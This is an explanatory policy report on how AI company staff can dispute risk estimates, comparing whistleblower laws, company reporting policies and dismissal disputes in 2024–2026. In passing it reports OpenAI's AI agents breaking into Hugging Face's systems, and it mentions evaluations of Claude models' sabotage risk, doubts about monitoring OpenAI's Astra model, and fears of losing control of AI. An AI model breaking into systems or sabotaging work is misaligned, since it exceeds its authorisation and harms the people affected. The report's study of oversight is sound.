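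The EU Whistleblower Directive covers more people than California's SB 53, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive defines feedback as information about what the employer has done or plans to do and why, so a company that takes no action should explain its reasons, which SB 53 does not require. The directive also protects people who go public if they reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, much as the right-to-warn letter's fourth principle would have done.

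The report must still concern an infringement. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", its term for large-scale dangers, so a researcher who believed that her company's tests were badly inadequate could argue that it had breached this duty. If the tests were adequate and she only interpreted the results differently, the argument would probably fail. A researcher employed in San Francisco might also struggle to use European law to challenge her dismissal.

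The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People who work with a model's developer can use it in any official EU language, and can receive updates and answer the office's questions while staying anonymous. Anonymous technical dissent needs this two-way communication. For the tool's first eight months, though, the EU's whistleblower directive did not yet protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act alone.

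The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, addresses dissent more directly. Its safety chapter asks signatories to promote a healthy "risk culture". In its examples of such a culture, staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk and say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. The company acts appropriately on what they report, reminds them of its whistleblower policy every year, and does not retaliate against those who inform the authorities. Because these are examples, a signatory need not adopt every one, and the code does not specify how the company should review a challenge or who should decide it.

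### Bills in Congress

No U.S. federal statute specifically protects AI company employees who report dangers. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792). The Senate sent it to its labour committee, and PolicySoup's bill-tracking page lists no activity there. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this attempt the best chance of a vote. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill in early December.

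S.1792 would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, or certain dangers, to their managers, regulators, the Attorney General or Congress. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. Sayidali and colleagues call the bill's standard considerably broader than California's, since it has no threshold for deaths or damage.

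Besides a substantial and specific danger, the bill requires a company's failure "to appropriately respond" to it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI, object that no other federal whistleblower law contains this wording. An employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response.

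The objection is especially serious for technical dissent. If the researcher's managers read her memo, discuss it for an hour and keep the estimate, they will regard that as an appropriate response, but her whole complaint is that it was not. The wording would still give companies a reason to answer dissents carefully, because a thorough written review would be their best evidence in court. A separate duty to answer would also give them such a reason, without making her protection depend on how well the company had behaved.

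Gitau and colleagues also found that the bill does not cover violations of state AI laws and may leave out staff of outside organisations that test models in partnership with a developer. They propose presuming retaliation when a company acts against an employee within 90 days of her report, and protecting employees' equity and visas.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office describes protection, including double back pay, for employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law. It does not mention protection for those who report dangers that break no rule. For three years, the draft would also override state laws aimed specifically at developing AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do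 Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would displace so much state law.

On 23 July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which is based on the draft's core provisions but omits the whistleblower section. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, points out that an employee could still report incidents through the confidential channel that the bill opens to the public, but could lose her job for doing so. The sponsors' summary lists SB 53 among the laws the bill would displace. Since the bill would displace only rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, California's ban on retaliation might survive, but much of what employees can now report as a violation would no longer be one.

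In September, three senators were also negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill, LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 the president and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

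None of these commitments gives staff a way to dispute a risk estimate. A new safety team may well include people who disagree with the company's judgments, but creating the team does not require anyone to answer them. The standards due in January could include a dissent procedure. Auditors could also ask to see every technical objection staff raised about a model, though this would help only if the company had kept a record.

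### Protecting a report and answering it

Most of these laws and bills regulate how a company may treat an employee who raises a concern, but few include requirements for handling her argument.

| | Covers a danger that breaks no rule? | What must the company tell the person reporting? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, above the threshold and for covered employees | Status and actions taken, monthly |
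| EU directive and AI Act | No | Actions and the grounds for them, within three months |
| S.1792 | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Nothing |
| Great American AI Act draft | No | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | No staff protection | Nothing |

Protection from retaliation affects whether staff file dissents, but it doesn't stop the organisation from wrongly rejecting correct ones. In the invented example for the three-factor formula, doubling the filing rate brought the share of serious errors corrected to 24 per cent. If a proper review also raised the share of correct dissents accepted from 50 to 75 per cent, 36 per cent of serious errors would be corrected (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.75). If a company protects dissenters but ignores their arguments, it may lose some of the extra filings that protection brought.

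Legislators have reasons to be cautious about requiring companies to answer staff objections. Judges are poorly placed to decide whether a model's biological tests were good enough, and a company might have to review many weak objections to find a strong one. But a court could check whether the company had given a written answer to the main argument, by a deadline, from someone who had not worked on the estimate, without deciding who was right about the risk. The number of cases might also be manageable, judging by how rarely NRC staff use their formal procedures.

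California could do much of this by requiring SB 53's monthly updates to include the company's reasons for rejecting an employee's argument and the name or role of the person who reviewed it. It would also have to open the process to employees who think a risk estimate is wrong but cannot yet show a substantial danger. A company could still give bad reasons, but its directors would receive them alongside the employee's argument and could ask an outside specialist to compare the two.

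## What AI companies' own policies provide

The law does little to make an AI company answer a technical argument, so a researcher who disputes a risk estimate depends mostly on what her employer has promised. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published procedures for reporting a breach, such as skipping a test that the company's safety framework requires. Their policies offer less to someone who agrees with the company about the danger but thinks a launch should wait for better safeguards, or to someone who disputes the risk estimate itself.

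### OpenAI's procedure for AI safety concerns

OpenAI was the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). In January 2026 it replaced the three-page policy with a 13-page one. The new Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026) has separate procedures for misconduct and for "AI Safety Concerns", and employees, interns and contractors can use both.

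A misconduct report normally leads to an investigation. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning it to a team, and normally updates the person who filed it within 30 days. After some cases, including those about retaliation, it may contact that person again 30 to 45 days later to ask whether anyone has punished them.

OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. This definition is much broader than the danger covered by the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53, because it sets no minimum number of casualties. OpenAI's examples include weak safeguards, gaps in testing and new risks from a model's capabilities. A researcher could therefore report a belief that the company's biological tests failed to draw out a model's full abilities.

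OpenAI prefers that an employee who disagrees with an official risk estimate say so in ordinary discussion, partly because judging such a concern takes a lot of context. But she can go to the Compliance team at any time, or use the company's Integrity Line, where Compliance can exchange messages with her without learning her name. Compliance then consults specialists and can take the matter to senior leaders, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises on the risks of new models), or to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

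Compliance at OpenAI determines whether "the right decision makers" are acting on "sufficient information". If they are, it can leave the decision alone. It does not have to find out whether the researcher is right. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation and that some employees may remain dissatisfied, because people can disagree about safety in good faith.

That test would catch some errors and miss others. If the people who approved the estimate had never seen the results of the researcher's experiment, they would have lacked information, and Compliance would have good reason to send them her results. If they had seen the results and wrongly dismissed them, Compliance could close the matter, because the right people would have decided with the right information. At Palo Verde, a reviewer who checked only who had decided and what documents they had used could easily have missed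 the doubtful maintenance assumption in the risk assessment.

OpenAI also asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is sensible advice for someone who has lost an argument about priorities, but it is less helpful to someone with a technical objection, who is usually disputing the reasoning itself.

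The policy sets no deadline for reviewing an AI safety concern. AIWI counts the new timelines among OpenAI's main improvements, but these periods of 2 and 30 days appear only in the misconduct procedure. The policy also doesn't require the Safety Advisory Group to record its reasons or any disagreement among its members. If two members agreed with the researcher and the rest did not, the board's committee might receive a recommendation that doesn't mention the split. National Intelligence Estimates address this problem by including an agency's dissent beside the majority's judgment.

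OpenAI's ban on retaliation covers subtle acts, such as isolating someone who has raised a concern, but not "honest feedback or performance management". The company needs an exception like this, or an underperforming employee could avoid criticism by filing a concern. But poor performance reviews were the most common complaint among Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff who reported backlash after filing non-concurrences. OpenAI does not explain how it would tell a fair review from a vindictive one.

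Staff can report to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company, but OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct. When it announced the policy, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its confidentiality agreements still prohibit revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. According to the appendix for European Union countries, the law there may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances. Outside the EU, the company has not adopted the right-to-warn letter's fourth principle.

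### Anthropic's breach reports and comments on drafts

Under its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic has a narrower procedure for raising concerns, but it also collects criticism of its risk estimates before adopting them. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026.

Anthropic's staff can report a possible breach of its framework anonymously or under their own names. They can send the report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the framework, or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, the recipients must include a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and update the board every quarter, including on reports it did not substantiate. If it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must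 tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

Anthropic published its detailed policy on these reports in December 2025. In March 2026, it posted an expanded version that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach (Anthropic, 2026), which could help someone who is unsure and does not want to accuse a colleague. In its first assessment, AIWI called the policy partial because it covers only breaches of the framework, and asked how it fitted with the company's other internal rules. On another page, Anthropic lists an emergency system for reporting harmful uses of its services and a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements.

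Anthropic's breach procedure suits staff who think colleagues skipped a required step, but it is a poor fit for those who think colleagues followed every step and reached the wrong estimate. They have a better opportunity to object while the company is drafting its risk report, which it publishes every three to six months. Specialists write a draft, and the company asks for internal feedback that concentrates on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report and the feedback, and decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then send their decision, the report and the feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a role in choosing the board.

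These comments resemble the NRC's non-concurrence more than its differing professional opinion (DPO), because staff make them before the company has adopted the estimate. Their advantage over both is that the directors see staff criticism even if nobody appeals. But the framework does not specify which employees the company asks, or whether their comments reach the board in full or in summary. Nobody has to answer the comments, whereas an NRC employee who files a non-concurrence can demand a written evaluation. Anthropic's chief executive could read a sound objection, disagree with it and approve the report without giving a reason.

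The July revision also reduced the number of people who can fully check an estimate. Anthropic previously had to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who hold regular clearance. Now it must share them with at least 200 employees, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information is both material to the risk and highly sensitive, and that the company is growing. In the three-factor formula, the change affects the chance that somebody notices an error. If it lowered that chance from 80 to 60 per cent in the earlier invented example, the channel would correct 9 per cent of serious errors instead of 12 (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5). The true loss may be much smaller, because the 200 probably include most of the people who know the subject.

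Staff who want to object to a launch have fewer formal options. Anthropic does not write a new risk report for every model, so months may pass between rounds of staff feedback. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, but the framework does not require it to collect staff feedback on that analysis. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant launch decisions, and the framework has no procedure for employees to ask the officer to reconsider one.

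Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. This goes a long way towards one of the things the right-to-warn signatories wanted. If Anthropic does offer an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the signer can disclose that the clause exists.

### METR's reviews of the risk reports

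The best public record of disagreement with an AI company's risk estimates comes from outsiders. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered a trial report in which Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by two Claude models to be very low but not negligible. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It found the evidence generally clear but criticised the strength of the reasoning in several places, and it listed its disagreements under a separate heading. Anthropic's framework calls for such a heading in the outside reviews it requires, along with headings for the adequacy of the information, the rigour of the analysis and recommendations for reducing risk.

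In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the February report's section on automated research. The second accounts for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make, and an appendix lists the differences between the two. Readers can therefore follow an objection and the response to it, as they can in a DPO file. In the second version, METR still did not think that the report adequately supported its conclusion.

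The reviews of the August report show that a reviewer can accept a company's overall verdict but reject part of its analysis. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference matters because a warning threshold is meant to prompt a company to act while the risk is still low.

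METR published that review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it concerned. Such a review can improve the next estimate, but it comes much too late to help an employee who objects to a launch.

Anthropic must commission a full outside review only when it has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The first condition has the same flaw as the NRC's screening of dissents by significance. If Anthropic underestimates what a model can do and wrongly concludes that it is below the threshold, it has no duty to commission the review that might catch the error. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review regardless of the company's conclusion. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not done so for the August report and thought it should next time.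 METR's reviews have therefore depended on Anthropic's willingness to have them.

The terms have become more favourable to the reviewer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. They saw little beyond the internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team has six members, with company laptops and desks. Anthropic can no longer veto what the team publishes.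 It can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

This arrangement could also help staff. Сизов quotes Anthropic as encouraging employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. A researcher whose managers had rejected her calculation could show it to a METR evaluator, who could check it against internal data and publish a conclusion. That comes close to the expert body that the right-to-warn signatories wanted, and it avoids publishing dangerous test results. But METR has no stated duty to examine her argument or reply, and it cannot make Anthropic change the estimate. Staff also need to know exactly what they may tell an evaluator, which was disputed when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers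 in October 2026.

Anthropic could withdraw this access, since no law requires it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive proposes such a law, listing embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation on frontier AI (Amodei, 2026). If the law also gave employees the right to submit technical objections to those evaluators and get an answer, it would turn informal conversations into a formal dissent channel.

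### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Much less is known about the other companies. In January 2026 AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies. xAI had told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, that its private policy applied only to its own employees, which would leave out contractors who test models. Transformer's December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that neither Meta nor Google's parent company answered questions about publishing a policy. One AI company, which AIWI declined to name, had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get companies to publish their policies.

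AIWI thinks companies that keep their policies private are unlikely to have stronger systems than OpenAI's. The suspicion is reasonable, but secrecy is weak evidence for it, since a company's lawyers might keep even a good procedure private. Secrecy also creates a problem for employees, who have to ask about a policy they cannot find. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports, based on interviews, that a large share of current and former staff did not know of their company's internal system or did not understand it. At least one interviewee said that managers automatically learned who had attended training on it.

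### The policies beside the DPO

The table compares the NRC's 2023 directive with what the companies have made public, using the five questions about dissent channels. The rows for Anthropic are based on its Responsible Scaling Policy.

| | Who may file? | Who reviews? | Who decides? | What goes on record? | Appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC: DPO | Employees and contractors, by name or through a manager | A panel, normally of three, chosen as far as possible from outside the dispute | Head of the responsible office, or a deputy | Case file with a reasoned decision, which the agency may publish | Yes, for employees |
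| OpenAI: AI safety concern | All personnel, including contractors, by name or anonymously | Compliance, with specialists | Compliance decides whether to escalate; who settles the argument is not stated | Compliance tracks each concern; publication not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic: breach report | Staff, by name or anonymously | The Responsible Scaling Officer, another executive or a director receives it; investigator not stated | Not stated | Report and findings, with quarterly updates to the board; public notice optional | Not stated |
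| Anthropic: comments on a draft risk report | Staff; which staff is not stated | Not stated | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Comments go to the board and the trust; publication not stated | Not stated |
| xAI | Employees only (2025) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, Meta | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

On this evidence, no company provides a full procedure for disputing a risk estimate. OpenAI accepts such disputes from anyone who works for it, but checks how the company made the decision instead of judging the argument. Anthropic invites criticism of the estimate itself and delivers it to the directors, but does not promise the critic a review or a reply. A company that accepted disputes from all its workers and delivered them to the board would have part of a channel, but would still need an independent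 reviewer and a written answer.

Some AI companies may handle these disputes well without a written procedure. Researchers who discuss test results every day may correct many errors before anyone thinks of filing a formal objection. A written procedure matters most when these informal discussions have failed, for example because a launch is near and the manager responsible for the estimate has stopped listening.

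### Ratings of the policies

Assessments of these policies go out of date quickly. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed companies in July 2025, OpenAI still had its first, three-page policy, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI preferred not to answer. In another round of the survey that November, Anthropic said its policy was still private (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Anthropic published its policy on breaches in December, and OpenAI issued a longer one in January 2026.

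AIWI rates only transparency, on three levels. A company at Level 0 discloses little more than that it has a policy. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, including its procedures, timelines and any appeal. Level 2 requires evidence about results, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, and how many people left the company after filing one. AIWI put OpenAI at Level 1, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and the French company Mistral at Level 0, and no company at Level 2. These ratings predate Anthropic's publication. AIWI did not rate Microsoft.

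Companies elsewhere publish such results. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 per cent released statistics on whistleblowing cases. For technical dissent, an AI company could also publish how many objections staff had raised against its risk estimates and how many of those objections had changed an estimate. Outsiders could then question the outcomes, as they can at the NRC because it published figures on DPO appeals, only one in 25 of which succeeded.

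AIWI also compared the 2024 version of OpenAI's policy with the European Union's whistleblower directive and the best-practice principles of the anti-corruption group Transparency International. It had legal and governance scholars review the analysis and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. In a preliminary assessment of the 2026 policy, it found that OpenAI had at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy when the recommendations arrived, so AIWI may not have caused the changes.

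The figure of eight out of 13 measures progress against AIWI's own list and includes partial improvements as well as large ones. The remaining gaps include the lack of an appeal and doubts about Compliance's independence from lawyers, personnel managers and executives. AIWI could not tell whether the specialists Compliance consults come from inside or outside the company. This is probably the most important open question for someone disputing a risk estimate, because an inside specialist may have helped write the estimate.

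AIWI advises staff to see a lawyer before raising a serious concern internally. It cites research by Kohn and others finding that over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. The advice may be prudent, but the figure does not show that internal reporting is riskier. If 95 of every 100 people who raise concerns start inside the company, and employers retaliate against both groups at the same rate, 95 per cent of the victims will be internal reporters. Most people do seem to start inside. According to figures that AIWI quotes from the US financial regulator, three-quarters of the people who won its whistleblower awards in 2021 had first tried to resolve the matter internally.

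### Adapting the DPO to an AI company

An AI company could build a procedure like the DPO largely from its existing processes. A researcher who disputes a finding would identify it, explain her reasons and propose an alternative. Three specialists who had not worked on the estimate, one of them from her own list, would agree with her on a summary of the issues and report on each one. The responsible executive would then accept or reject their conclusions in writing. Her objection, the specialists' report and the executive's reasons would go to the board, which could hear an appeal. Anthropic already gives its directors staff feedback on each risk report, so it would mainly need to add the specialist review and require the executive to reply.

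Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August contains a section in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews the assessment of misalignment. Anthropic could also publish a short version of its employees' unresolved objections in a similar section. Readers would then learn of a disagreement when they read the estimate, even if the specialists had not finished their work.

Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work, and they normally report to the board instead of to the managers they examine. They could sample staff objections each year and check whether someone independent had reviewed them, whether the reply addressed the main argument, and whether the employee's pay or position had since changed. They could also look for objections that never entered the procedure by reading comments on drafts and interviewing people who had resigned.

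Auditors would be less useful for deciding who was right about a model. Anthropic already promises a yearly outside review of whether it followed the framework's main procedures, and specifies that the review will not cover "substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that the company had asked for comments, collected them and sent them to the directors, but miss that the best comments showed the estimate to be wrong. A company would therefore need specialists to answer the dissents and auditors to check that the answers were honest.

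Small firms may have too few specialists to review a dissent internally. If only five people at a company understand its biological tests and three of them wrote the estimate, two remain, and one of those may be the dissenter. But dissents might be rare enough for a small firm to hire outside reviewers for each one. NRC staff have filed roughly one DPO a year for every 1,000 employees, and at that rate a firm of 300 people would get one about every three years. Anthropic already uses outside evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the consultancy Accenture and METR. AI researchers might file more often than nuclear engineers, since they have no agreed way of calculating the risks they argue about.

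Speed is a harder problem. The 2023 DPO procedure had a goal of 135 business days, or 27 weeks. Anthropic publishes a risk report at least every six months, so an answer at that pace could arrive after the company had replaced the disputed estimate. The NRC's 2026 target of 11 to 21 business days would fit better, though a panel would struggle to repeat a long series of model tests in that time. A company could send the objection to its decision-makers immediately, before the specialists finish reviewing it, so that no one approves a launch without at least knowing about it.

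If every objection could delay a release, any employee could block a launch for several weeks, and a company with strong competitors would be tempted to narrow the procedure until nobody could use it. The company could instead limit delays to cases where the model would cross a danger threshold if the dissenter were right. Reviewers could then take a few days to check the argument for obvious flaws. Most objections would cause no delay under this rule, but one about a missed weapons capability would.

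Companies also have secrets to protect, including some that would be dangerous to publish. This justifies restricting who reads a file, but not skipping the review. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, so it could choose reviewers from that group without revealing anything new to them. It already discloses where it has redacted a public report, and could do the same for a published dissent. If the group of insiders is very small, however, colleagues will guess who wrote an anonymous objection.

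The hardest objection to answer is that a researcher who loses an appeal to an AI company's board has nobody with the NRC's power to turn to. The owner of Millstone rebuilt its employee concerns program under an order that kept three reactors shut until the NRC was satisfied. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review and METR can publish one, but neither can order Anthropic to change an estimate. A board may also be reluctant to overrule its chief executive when doing so would delay a valuable product.

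California's SB 53 offers a partial substitute, because the largest developers can be fined under it for breaking their published safety frameworks. If a company wrote its dissent procedure into its framework, it would break state law by failing to give a researcher the independent review or written answer she was due. She could then report the company to the Attorney General without proving anything about the size of the risk. Anthropic would have to put the procedure in the framework it uses for SB 53, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies would have a reason to leave the procedure out, since they face no fine for breaking a promise made only in an internal policy.

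## Disputes inside AI companies, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024, six months before OpenAI published its first procedure for raising concerns, news broke that it had dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner had taken a warning to members of the board. He worked on the Superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems more capable than people. The company accused both researchers of leaking confidential information, according to a report by The Information cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK, but it was not clear what the two had supposedly leaked.

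### A memo to OpenAI's board

Aschenbrenner gave his account in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Zvi Mowshowitz, who summarised the interview, warned readers that it was only one side. Aschenbrenner said that in 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he said, he sent the memo to a couple of board members, and the company gave him a formal warning for sharing it. He also refused to sign the letter in which most of the staff demanded that the board resign.

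By his account, the alleged leak was a document about preparing for very advanced AI. He had checked it for sensitive material before sending it to three outside researchers for comment. He said that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him the security memo was a major reason.

OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that it appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they had not led to his departure. It also disagreed with his description of its security. His account and OpenAI's conflict on why he lost his job, and nobody has published a document that would settle the question.

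The original disagreement was about a risk, how easily a foreign government could steal the company's secrets, so the memo comes close to a minority technical judgment. Outside security specialists could have tested the claim by trying to break in and recorded their findings. OpenAI could still have dismissed Aschenbrenner for a genuine leak, but the board would have had better evidence than his memo and the managers' reply. A case file opened when he submitted the memo would also have recorded whether the company treated it as a legitimate concern or as an offence.

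### The October 2026 dismissals

The Wall Street Journal was the first to report a second dispute, on 1 October, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The three said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers.

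After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI let two safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident. Korbak was METR's technical contact for that work, and Balesni helped with OpenAI's own investigation. Wang was a programme manager. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that she had also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up, and that AI company employees used it in an open letter that July.

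The table gives the reasons that each of the three says OpenAI gave for the dismissal, and their replies.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the employee's account | Employee's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; no details, and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
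| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not complete her request to remove it |

OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* reported that the company said on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific violations or link them to METR.

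OpenAI went slightly further in its statement to NPR, saying that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. This wording suggests that some of the alleged mishandling involved that work, which fits what Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI told them. It does not show whether they broke a rule. METR declined to comment.

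### The letter and the company's answer

On 8 October the three, who no longer worked at OpenAI, published a four-page letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They had addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to a TechCrunch report that Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) cites. Under OpenAI's policy, the Compliance team can also pass an employee's safety concern to the first two bodies.

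The researchers asked OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor what its models do, to keep its promise to bring outside evaluators into the company, and to let its safety staff talk openly with outside researchers. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a reason to end METR's work or restrict its access. They also denied giving The Information the material for its 1 September article on whether OpenAI could still monitor its Astra model. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Aschenbrenner had said much the same about his document in 2024.

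An unnamed research leader at OpenAI wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that it had circulated the memo the day before the letter became public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators more access. Both sides said they wanted the same policies but disagreed about what the three researchers had done. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* still reported the same competing explanations on 23 October.

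Judging by these statements, the dispute was not about a risk estimate, since neither side says that OpenAI dismissed the three for challenging a finding about a particular model. Their request about monitoring affects future estimates, because a company that cannot follow what its models are doing has less evidence about how dangerous they are. But a panel of technical specialists would have had little to decide about the dismissals.

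An independent check on the proposed dismissals, like the Millstone executive board's review of disciplinary actions, would have been more useful. Reviewers could have asked which document each person shared, which rule prohibited it and who had authorised the contact. Some of the facts should be easy to establish, since a company's IT department normally keeps a record of requests to remove access, and the email system could show whether Wang opened the executive's messages after she stopped needing them. OpenAI's investigators may have looked at all this. But if Korbak's account is right, he never learned the details, so he could not correct any mistakes in them.

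Employers can give an employee a written explanation even when they have good reasons not to discuss the case in public, such as the privacy of the people involved. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns, but said he did not expect it to.

California's SB 53 might not have helped much, because it does not protect reports to outside evaluators such as METR. An employee whose concern is serious enough to qualify could therefore be better protected if she wrote to the Attorney General than if she talked to evaluators her employer had invited in.

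Colleagues cannot tell which account is true, but both give them a reason to say less to evaluators. If OpenAI is right, three experienced people crossed a limit that the company has not publicly defined. The researchers' account implies that staff can lose their jobs for doing them well. OpenAI could reduce the worry about unclear limits without discussing the three researchers, by giving staff a written list of what they may tell evaluators and naming someone who can approve doubtful cases in advance.

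### Objecting by resigning

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon objected by resigning, which he announced on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He warned of unsafe development practices and said people were underestimating what AI could do, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Within days, his posts had more than 100 million views and three senators were working on the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

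In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Within days, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said that AI development needed to slow down.

Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, had urged AI whistleblowers to testify, and Coxon appeared at her request on 5 October (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, The Straits Times, 2026). *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that he told the Council he thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. The same article reports that Logan Graham replied for Anthropic that getting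 AI wrong "has real consequences" and that the company welcomed "smart regulation".

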